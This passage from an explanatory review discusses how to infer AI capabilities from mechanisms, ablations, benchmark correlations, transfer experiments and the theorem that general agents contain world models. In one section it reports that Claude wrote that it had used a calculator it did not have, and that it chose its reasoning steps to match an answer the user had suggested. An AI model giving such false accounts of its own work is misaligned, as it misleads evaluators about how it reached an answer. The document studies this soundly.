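To test the account, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Average accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by 29 points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems, so the damage was fairly specific. The model still solved most of the problems to which the rule applied because its other rules still favoured the right answer. Disabling the neurons for several of a problem's rules at once reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply to it.

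The account is less successful at explaining mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what Nikankin and colleagues expected. The rules' total support for the right answer was, however, slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. A researcher who knew all the rules could therefore describe roughly how the model adds and still be unable to predict reliably which problems it will fail.

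The result may also depend on how the model receives numbers. Llama3-8B takes in every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it cannot easily work digit by digit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which small transformers trained on multi-digit addition processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions.

Lindsey and colleagues found an estimator-like method in Claude 3.5 Haiku that also combines partial clues. They studied the model by building a replacement model that uses 30 million features, many of them recognisable concepts, in place of the neurons. For any prompt, they can graph which features influence which others. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original.

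An example about state capitals shows how such a test works. Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the intermediate step affects the answer. The graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route, which means Claude used both reasoning and memory.

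### A model's account of its own method

It would be much easier to ask a model how it got an answer. Anthropic raises the question of whether the steps that Claude writes out are the ones it actually took. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for three calculations:

- For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. Claude really did work out the square root of 64.
- For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph suggests that it guessed.
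- For another cosine problem, the user had suggested an answer. Claude chose its intermediate steps to arrive at that answer.

These examples show that a plausible explanation can accompany a guess. They were selected from the outputs of a model released in 2024, so they don't show how often written explanations are false. Before citing a model's explanation as evidence of its mechanism, an evaluator needs an independent check that the stated steps affected the answer.

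### One picture from two networks

A network's internal organisation may also affect what it can learn next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved image-making networks without a fixed target. The researchers trained the other conventionally to reproduce the finished skull.

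The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but they differ greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues drew each neuron's activity as an image, and these images were far more orderly in the evolved network. When the researchers varied the weights, the evolved network was also much better at varying the underlying concepts in the picture while preserving its regularities.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network holds one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that alter hair colour might also alter the leaves in the background. They suggest that large AI models may have the same fault, and that it could limit the models' ability to generalise,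 create and keep learning.

The experiment gives only weak support to this claim about large models. The researchers largely accept this, describing the picture networks as a toy domain and an analogy. A network that only has to copy one picture also gains little from reusing a concept, whereas the same concepts recur across the vast number of texts used to train a language model.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations were unique to that operation, and the rest were also used for other operations. The bag of heuristics they describe looks fractured, but its pieces work together on the same problem. Kumar and colleagues are mainly concerned about separate pieces that do the same job in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of Claude's internal computations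 are abstract and work across very different contexts, though they chose their examples from the cases their method could explain.

Kumar and colleagues' example can be tested directly. If a model uses separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, teaching it a better arithmetic method in calculus problems should not improve its arithmetic in physics problems. If it does, the two probably share a mechanism.

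### The limits of internal evidence

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In the model where neuron groups A and B could each add, either would reproduce the behaviour, so neither would be *the* addition circuit. The Pizza network's extra circles and Llama's overlapping rules show that real networks have this redundancy too. Where a circuit ends also depends on how much performance loss the researcher accepts, since a larger circuit usually reproduces the behaviour more closely.

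If performance survives an ablation, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have made up for its loss. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the ablation may have damaged something general, such as the ability to read numbers. Researchers can partly resolve this ambiguity by ablating the same number of unrelated neurons for comparison, and by checking tasks that shouldn't depend on the component.

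Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for anyone judging a current model. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on one task, and their measurements apply only to that task. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and say that even in those cases their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. When they tested a circuit that makes Claude decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people, they had to push its features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, which suggests other mechanisms were also involved.

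Better methods may improve on this, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current ones are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety. They warn that relying on these methods can create false confidence when an explanation is partial or mistaken, and they recommend combining internal evidence with behavioural tests.

### When a mechanism can serve as a measure

Most of these findings explain a score that researchers already had. To use an internal quantity as a measure of capability, researchers must be able to calculate it without first knowing how well the model performs. The quantity should also predict success on tasks that weren't used to choose it, and changing it inside the model should change performance as expected.

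Restricted loss comes close to measuring ability in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, since it tracked the growth of an ability before the test score did. But another network may use different circles, so a researcher would have to analyse that network before calculating its restricted loss. The number that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza is easier to calculate for new networks. It identifies the algorithm but doesn't measure ability, because both algorithms reach 100% accuracy.

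The probes that Dawes and colleagues built are a more practical candidate. On the tree puzzles, the probes were more accurate in larger reasoning models, which also solved more puzzles, and on answers that a model got right. But the comparison covers only three model sizes, and the researchers left out the chat models because none solved more than 20% of the puzzles. On HiBench, a separate set of tasks about hierarchies, the probes read depth very well on the part the researchers examined most closely, with a correlation of 0.91. However, ablation there spoiled some right answers and corrected some wrong ones. High probe accuracy is therefore not yet a reason to expect a high success rate on a new task.

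Knowing the mechanism helps an evaluator most when a claim about the model goes beyond what she can test, such as the claim that it can add numbers of any length. If she found that the model reuses one carrying step for every column, she would have a reason to expect right answers on longer sums. A perfect score on sums up to 1,000 would not give her that reason if the model relied on a bag of heuristics that covers only those sums.

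## Testing whether one capability depends on another

People often take success at one task as evidence about another. They may assume that a model that solves competition mathematics can follow instructions, because mathematics seems to depend on following instructions. But "depends on" has several meanings, and people often use research that supports one of them to argue for another.

### Four kinds of dependence

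Someone who says that capability B depends on capability A may have any of these findings in mind:

- *Correlation*: models that are better at A also tend to be better at B.
- *Transfer*: learning A helps a model learn B.
- *Use*: a model uses A when it does B.
- *Necessitation*: no system of a stated kind can have B and lack A.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
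| Correlation | Scores on A and B from many models that aren't copies of one another | No correlation in a larger and more varied sample |
| Transfer | Models that train on A as well as B end up better at B than models with the same amount of other training | No advantage over those other models |
| Use | Disabling A in a model damages B more than disabling a similar amount of something else | B survives the loss of A and of any backup for it |
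| Necessitation | An argument that covers every system of the stated kind | One system of that kind that has B and lacks A |

One capability can correlate with another, help a system learn it, or be used in performing it without being necessary for it. Large models may be better than small ones at both adding and translating, even though neither ability plays any part in the other. A child may learn to add with beads and later add without them. The column adder uses carrying to add two-digit numbers, but the estimator gets the same sums right without carrying.

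One capability can also depend on another without the two being correlated. If every model in a sample is equally good at reading questions, for example, that ability can't correlate with anything. Correlation also has no direction, so it can't show which of two capabilities depends on the other.

### Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, set out to measure how much a model's success on familiar benchmarks relies on each of ten abilities. Six are kinds of reasoning: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other four are common sense about causes, recalling details from a passage (contextual recall), recalling facts learned in training (long-term knowledge), and understanding how people or things are related.

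Their method has four steps:

1. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. One example of a quantitative question asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 5, gives away 2 and buys 3.
2. For each ability, the researchers estimated how important every weight in the model under study was for answering that ability's questions.
3. They ablated the most important 1.024% of the weights in the model's MLP layers, the transformer's blocks of neurons. This gave ten damaged copies of the model, one for each ability.
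4. They ran the original model and the damaged copies on ten benchmarks and compared the scores.

The importance of a weight *θ* is

I = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

where *L* is the model's loss on the questions and ∂*L*/∂*θ* is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero moves it by its full value, so the product estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01. The estimate treats each weight separately, but the researchers then removed tens of millions of weights at once, and the combined effect could be quite different.

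Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each read 50 of the questions and chose the ability that each question tested. They agreed with the intended label 92.2% of the time, but only 74% of the time for one ability. Their agreement, like that between GPT-4o and people about what tasks demand, is not evidence of how the model answers the questions.

The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's above-chance performance that it loses:

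AIS = (P − P\*) / (P − C)

Here *P* is the original model's accuracy, *P\** is the damaged copy's accuracy, and *C* is the accuracy expected from guessing. A score of 1 means that the damaged copy does no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means that the damage made no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning reduced accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 0.773 to 0.7422. The model has to write out its answer, so *C* is 0:

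(0.773 − 0.7422) / 0.773 = 0.040

On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions that the model answers from memory, the same damage reduced accuracy from 0.1789 to 0.1357:

(0.1789 − 0.1357) / 0.1789 = 0.241

| Weights removed | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AIS | NQ-Open accuracy | NQ-Open AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | | 17.9% | |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.040 | 13.6% | 0.241 |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 0.049 | 12.0% | 0.328 |

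By this measure, removing the weights for "quantitative reasoning" hurt factual recall six times as much as it hurt mathematics. Those weights probably also serve other functions, since factual questions are unlikely to need more quantitative reasoning than word problems do. Removing the weights for contextual recall even hurt mathematics slightly more than removing those for quantitative reasoning did.

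The size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures disagree. Kim and colleagues' full table of Ability Impact Scores gives 0.060 for GSM8K and 0.070 for NQ-Open, which don't match the accuracies they report for the same ablation. If the table is right, scores fall almost equally on the two benchmarks, which is still not what one would expect from a selective loss of quantitative reasoning. In the same table, long-term knowledge has the largest effect on GSM8K, at 0.091, and quantitative reasoning ties for sixth among the ten abilities.

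Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels such as "math" don't fully describe what the benchmarks measure. This may well be true, but the scores support it only if each ablation mainly removes the ability it is named after.

### Controls for an ablation

The researchers had good reason to worry about general damage. When they removed the same share of weights from the whole model, including the attention heads, the quantitative ablation left it barely able to write. In the one sample answer they print, it repeats the same few calculations without reaching an answer. Its accuracy fell to 9.0% on GSM8K and 1.6% on NQ-Open. The Ability Impact Scores would be 0.88 and 0.91, which, without knowledge of this damage, would suggest that both benchmarks rely almost entirely on quantitative reasoning.

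They therefore restricted the ablation to MLP layers, which kept the model fluent. But a fluent model can still have lost more than one ability. In one sample problem, a woman works 8 hours a day and walks for 5 minutes every hour. After 5 days she has walked for 200 minutes, but a copy of the model with MLP damage answered 12,000. Its multiplications were all correct, but it multiplied the 5 minutes by the number of minutes she worked instead of the number of hours. That looks more like a failure to understand the problem than a loss of arithmetic.

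A random-ablation control measures how much harm comes from removing a given number of weights, whichever ones they are. The researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers, repeats this several times, and compares the results with those of the targeted ablation. If random removal also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 3 points, the 3-point loss from removing "quantitative" weights would be little evidence that the score depends on those weights in particular.

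However, removing random weights may be too weak a control. Many weights have little effect on anything, while the importance formula selects weights that strongly affect performance on the questions used to test the ability, including any weights that matter for reading text in general. A stricter control would remove weights that are equally important for an unrelated task.

Another control, double dissociation, comes from the study of people with brain damage. If a patient can no longer do arithmetic but still remembers facts, the two abilities may be separate, or arithmetic may be more demanding, so that any damage affects it first. A second patient who can't remember facts but can still do arithmetic would rule out the explanation that arithmetic is just more demanding. The equivalent in a model would be one ablation that damages mathematics but not factual recall, and another that does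 the reverse.

Kim and colleagues don't report a random ablation, a test for double dissociation, or how the damaged copies did on the questions used to choose the weights. Without those results, there is no direct evidence that the copy without "quantitative reasoning" lost more of that ability than of the other nine.

The ten ablations can still serve as partial controls for one another. Quantitative reasoning and contextual recall show no double dissociation, since removing the weights for contextual recall did more damage to both benchmarks. A more encouraging pattern appears in the full table of scores, where CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense:

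| Weights removed | CommonsenseQA AIS | NQ-Open AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoning | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.036 | 0.086 |

Each ablation lowers scores more on a different benchmark, and ablating the weights for long-term knowledge has the larger effect on factual questions, as expected. If one ablation were simply more destructive than the other, it would lower scores more on both benchmarks. The ablations therefore seem at least partly specific. But both ablations lower scores on both benchmarks, the table has no error bars, and some of the NQ-Open scores conflict with the reported accuracies.

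Other results look more like general damage. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, all ten ablated models scored between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that programming needs a broad range of abilities. But the same pattern would appear if programming were sensitive to the loss of any important weights. Random ablations would help distinguish the two explanations.

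They also argue that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, because some ablations seemed to improve scores on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They describe gains of 1 to 2 percentage points, but the most negative Ability Impact Score for LogiQA is −0.0098. On a test with four options, that corresponds to a gain of at most 0.0098 × 0.75, or about 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

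The choice of 1.024% is another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues tried shares between 0.001% and 4.096% and chose this one because it was the smallest that gave a clear signal specific to each ability. If researchers choose a setting because its effects look specific, those effects are weaker evidence of specificity. Dawes and colleagues, whose own ablations raised similar doubts, recommend stricter use of held-out data when choosing layers and interventions.

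Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and found the profiles broadly consistent. They rescaled each profile and compared them using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.64, but the measure is very lenient. Two models whose ten scores were evenly spaced and in exactly opposite orders would also have a similarity of about 0.64.

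Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted the internal features of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, into 270 groups and linked the groups to 45 capabilities. Suppressing the groups most strongly linked to a capability reduced the probability of right answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did. However, the researchers had chosen the links partly by how active each group was during the task and partly by the effect of intervening on it. Suppressing a group that is inactive during a task is bound to have little effect, so a better control would use unrelated groups that are equally active.

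### Inferring an order from scores

An ablation experiment can show what a model uses for a task, but only for one model at a time. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a causal order in the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They inferred three capabilities, with general problem solving influencing instruction following, which in turn influences mathematics. If one capability influences another in this sense, an intervention on the first, such as further training, would also change the second.

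The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are versions of a few base models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Versions of the same base model tend to share its strengths. If one base model is better than another at both reasoning and mathematics, the two scores will rise together across their fine-tuned versions, even if improving a model's reasoning never improves its mathematics.

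Jin and colleagues therefore analysed each base model's descendants separately. They summarised each family's scores using three dimensions and compared those dimensions across the eight most common base models. Five families had almost identical dimensions, at most 0.03 apart, and the other three were at least 0.23 away from those five. The researchers kept the five, then dropped Qwen2-7B because the remaining four fitted a common order better. They say their causal conclusions apply only to those four: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

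To determine the direction of the arrows, which correlations alone can't show, the method needs several assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, with the same weights in every family.
- The arrows form no loops and have the same order in every family, but their strengths differ enough between families.
- Each capability also has its own source of variation, such as training aimed at that capability. These sources are independent of one another, and each directly affects only one capability.
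- The sources don't follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution.

With the last two assumptions, a standard technique called independent component analysis can find combinations of benchmark scores that isolate each source within a family. Jin and colleagues then compare the combinations across families. The combination that isolates the source of the first capability in the order should be the same in every family, apart from scale, because no other capability influences the first. The combination for the second has to subtract the influence of the first, and the amount to subtract varies between families, but the rest of the combination should again match. They searched for the arrangement closest to this pattern. Their measure of how far the sources depart from independence, where 0 is a perfect fit, was 0.04.

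The names of the capabilities come from the benchmarks that match them best. The first tracks scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The second tracks scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The third is almost identical to scores on the hardest problems in MATH.

Ordinary training could violate the assumptions. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model on instructions and mathematics problems at the same time. That would directly affect two capabilities, and the analysis could mistake the resulting pattern for evidence that one depends on the other.

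The strength of an arrow also depends on how the researchers define the later capability. Jin and colleagues explain that the method can't distinguish a later capability from a mixture of that capability and earlier ones, so they chose the mixtures that best matched a benchmark. Suppose the arrow from instruction following to mathematics has a strength of 0.3 in one family and 0.6 in another. Redefining the mathematics factor by subtracting 0.3 units of instruction following would fit the scores equally well, but the strengths would become 0 and 0.3, removing the arrow from the first family.

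Jin and colleagues also intervened directly by fine-tuning models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, to see whether the models would get better at mathematics too. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, was not among the four base models.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
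| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Jin and colleagues cite these results, and those of ordinary instruction-tuned models, as evidence of substantial improvement in mathematics. In this experiment, however, only the two Qwen models improved on MATH, by 5 and 3 points. Llama-3-8B gained 38 points on IFEval and none on MATH. The researchers do expect a weaker effect in Llama models, because the arrow is weaker there. IFEval is also a poor measure of the intervention's success, because the models had trained on its prompts.

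The ordinary instruction-tuned models improved more. Those based on Qwen2.5-14B averaged 55% on MATH, compared with 29% for the base model. The researchers left out models specialised in mathematics, but general instruction training can still include mathematics problems, so instruction following may not have caused the gain.

Even a correct arrow would not establish necessitation. In the Llama-3-8B family, the estimated relation between the first two capabilities is

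instruction following = 2.76 × general problem solving + 24 × its own source

General problem solving has a standard deviation of 5.69 in this family, so it contributes a standard deviation of 2.76 × 5.69 = 15.7 to instruction following, and the separate source contributes 24. The corresponding variances are about 247 and 576, so general problem solving accounts for only about 30% of the variance in instruction following. A model can be below average at general problem solving and still follow instructions well if the separate source raises its score enough.

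The arrow from instruction following to mathematics may partly reflect how MATH is scored. Jin and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems require a model to interpret the question and format its answer correctly, and they warn that gains on MATH may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. In that case, the benchmark score depends on following the format but the reasoning does not, as with Claude's rejected grids on ConceptARC.

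### Training with and without a supposed prerequisite

Researchers can test for transfer more directly by controlling what a model learns. Sun and colleagues did this when arguing that capabilities form a hierarchy, with simple retrieval and recall supporting more abstract reasoning. They trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, on artificial tasks with about 2 million examples each.

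The higher-level task was two-step reasoning, such as combining "Ann's teacher is Bob" with "Bob lives in Lima" to work out where Ann's teacher lives. In one version, the facts were in the prompt, so the supporting skill was retrieving information from text. In another, the model had to know the facts from training, so the supporting skill was recall. A third version mixed the two.

A model trained on both retrieval and reasoning is trained on more examples than one trained only on reasoning, and might do better for that reason alone. To match the total, the researchers gave the comparison models two or three times as many reasoning examples. They trained five copies of each model, each from a different random starting point.

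Adding the supporting skill improved two-step reasoning in all three versions, and in the mixed version adding both skills gave the best results. The *t* values (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) ranged from 5.9 to 26.2 for retrieval, 6.7 to 9.1 for recall, and 14.6 to 42.8 for the mixed version. Such large values make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the gains were, because even a small difference gives a high *t* value if the five runs are very similar.

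This is good evidence of transfer in small models on artificial tasks, since extra practice at reasoning helped less than the same number of examples of a simpler skill. The reason is less clear, because the comparison controls for the number of examples but not for their variety. It would help to add models trained on reasoning and an unrelated simple task. In the version that relies on stored facts, the recall examples may also have taught the models facts that the reasoning questions required, in which case part of the benefit came from knowing more facts rather than from better recall.

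Sun and colleagues describe the results as evidence for a "prerequisite structure", but a prerequisite in the strict sense is something a learner can't do without. Establishing that would require showing that models trained only on reasoning keep failing even with much more training, not just that retrieval training helps.

Even that result would concern retrieval *training*, not the ability to retrieve. A model might learn to retrieve single facts by practising two-step questions, since each question involves two of them. To find out whether two-step reasoning requires the ability to retrieve facts, a researcher should test single-fact retrieval in models that have learned the reasoning task. One model that reliably answered the two-step questions but couldn't retrieve the single facts, even with good elicitation, would refute the claim. If every model tested could retrieve them, the claim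 would be more plausible, but a model with a different design or training might still be a counterexample.

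## Proving that one capability requires another

A proof can rule out the counterexamples that testing might miss, because it covers every system that fits a definition. The earlier argument that an adder must carry if it works from right to left and sees one column at a time is a small proof of this kind. But a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and an evaluator needs other evidence to show that a real system does.

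The most ambitious proofs of this kind concern agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. These proofs address whether an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

### The regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Engineers often build a model of a system before designing its regulator, but they used to regard this as optional. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

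Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than this. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which is a rule that always gives the same action in the same circumstances. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy itself as the model. But if keeping a valve open were the best action in every state, a regulator that did nothing else would count as a model of the system, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

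To prove a theorem about models that do make predictions, Richens and colleagues had to assume much more about what the agent can do.

### Environments, goals and regret

An environment has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability for every combination of a state, an action and an outcome:

P(s′ | s, a)

A transition probability is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that sometimes sticks. Here *s* is standing at the closed door, *a* is pushing, and *s′* is the door being open. If a push works 70% of the time, the transition probability is 0.7. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

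The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible.
- The transition probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and action.
- The agent always sees the true state.
- The agent's policy is deterministic.

The simplest goal is to reach some state, or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. If a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, its goal has two alternative sequences and a depth of 3.

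The agent need not be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to some maximum depth,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

where *δ* is the maximum failure rate. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 60% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 48% of the time. Because the standard is relative, an agent isn't penalised for goals that nobody could reach.

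Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent meets these conditions for goals of depth greater than 1, its policy determines a world model. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

To find the probability that a push opens the door, an evaluator gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

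- Push first, then try the door *n* times and succeed at most *k* times.
- Wait first, then try the door *n* times and succeed more than *k* times.

The first action only commits the robot to one of the alternatives and isn't one of the *n* tries. After each try, the robot can always get back to the closed door, because every state is reachable. It can't change the odds of a push, so the better alternative depends only on the transition probability. With ten tries and a probability of 0.7, the chances are as follows:

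| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | At most 8 |

As *k* rises from zero, an ideal agent keeps choosing "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 7, then switches. It switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to *n* times the probability.

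The published algorithm looks for the smallest *k* at which the agent chooses "at most *k*". Calling this value *k\**, it returns

(k\* − ½) / n = 6.5 / 10 = 0.65

To prove their general error bound, Richens and colleagues use *k\**/*n* instead, which gives exactly 0.70 here. The exact answer is partly luck, because an ideal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. With more than ten tries, the range shrinks, and so does the difference between the two formulas. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

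An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but the regret bound limits how wrong it can be. Choosing "more than 7" when *k* is 7 would give the robot a 38.3% chance of success instead of 61.7%, which is 62% as good. An agent with a *δ* of 0.2 has to do at least 80% as well as the best, so it must still switch at 7. With a *δ* of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The general limit on the error is

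|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)) )

where *P̂* is the estimate and *P* the true probability. Richens and colleagues state it in terms of goal depth, which is 2*n* + 1 because each try takes two steps and the opening action takes one. For the door and ten tries, the error is at most 0.145 if *δ* is 0 and 0.205 if *δ* is 0.5. With 1,000 tries it is at most 0.046 even if *δ* is 0.9. An agent that is only guaranteed to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent must therefore still have learned a good deal about the door, provided that the guarantee extends to goals of depth 2,001.

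Rare outcomes are an exception. If a push breaks the handle once in 1,000 tries, an agent that treats breakage as impossible would still choose correctly in every question about ten tries. Ignoring the risk would affect its choices only for goals that involve many more tries.

### Why short-term goals reveal nothing

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that a different method would not help, because even an optimal policy for goals that must all be achieved immediately after the first action puts no limit on any transition probability.

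Suppose pushing opens a door 70% of the time and pulling opens it 40% of the time. An agent that wants the door open at the next step only has to know that pushing is better. It would make the same choice if the figures were 7% and 4%, so its choice reveals which probability is higher, but not how high either one is. Repeated tries reveal the size of the probabilities because the agent has to judge how many successes to expect.

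An agent needs information about transition probabilities to succeed at goals several steps long, but not to succeed at immediate goals.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a capable agent understands causes. Suppose smoke and the sound of an alarm always appear in the same step. To reach its goals, an agent has to know how likely they are to appear together, but not which causes the other. The direction of causation would matter only if someone changed the environment, for instance by taking out the alarm's battery. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one about changed environments and conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

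### Recovering models in experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on simulated agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps, and they trained ten agents for each walk length.

They used simpler questions than those in the proof. The agent had to choose, for example, between ten successes in a row and *k* failures in a row. For the door, the chance of ten successes is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures and 2.7% for three. An ideal agent therefore switches to ten successes when *k* is 3, and the simplified algorithm uses that switch to estimate a success probability of about 0.72.

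These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped little when an agent had hardly any training. The questions could measure the agent's view of the environment more precisely, but that view was inaccurate.

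Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, because average performance is much easier to measure than worst-case performance.

However, all the agents were model-based by design. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training and planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiments show that it can recover a model from behaviour. They didn't test whether it also works on agents that were built without an explicit model and break the theorem's assumptions.

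### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two of the theorem's assumptions are especially unrealistic for current AI systems, which often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For a randomised agent, the evaluator looks for the *k* at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most *k*" than the alternative. This works only if *δ* is below ½. An agent that chose between the alternatives by tossing a coin, then pursued its choice as well as possible, would succeed half the time whatever the transition probability was. The best possible agent would succeed at most twice as often, so a *δ* of ½ would allow an agent whose choices contain no information about that probability.

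The limit on the error is also looser for randomised agents. For the door with 1,000 tries and a *δ* of 0.2, it is about 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a deterministic agent.

The result for hidden states is less informative than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The robot succeeds if the door opened at most seven times, whether or not it could tell. After its first action, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely.

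Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. If all states looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, because moving at random would no longer be good enough. The extension removes the assumption that the agent sees everything, but it doesn't show what an agent must learn about hidden parts of the world to reach goals it can check for itself.

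Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at. In the original proof, the question about ten tries lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure as separate sequences. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. For a deterministic agent with a *δ* below ½, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

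### What the proof leaves open about mechanism

A robot could always choose correctly at the door by using a stored table. For ten tries, the table needs an entry for each *k* from 0 to 10, with "wait" for 0 to 6 and "push" for 7 to 10. The number 0.7 isn't in the table, and the robot never calculates it, but anyone who read the entries could work out that the probability is between about 0.645 and 0.741.

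Another robot might estimate the probability from experience, store it as a number, and use it to plan. Both robots satisfy the theorem, because it concerns what can be worked out from a policy. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but acknowledge that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. An agent that reaches enough multi-step goals must therefore have this information, but different mechanisms can enable it to reach them.

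Strictly speaking, Richens and colleagues have proved that a capability requires certain information, but not that it requires the separate capability of using that information to make predictions. The robot with the table, for example, couldn't answer if someone asked how likely the door was to open, although an evaluator could calculate the probability from the robot's choices.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Someone who reads that all general agents contain world models may therefore imagine a simulator inside the agent, which the proof does not establish.

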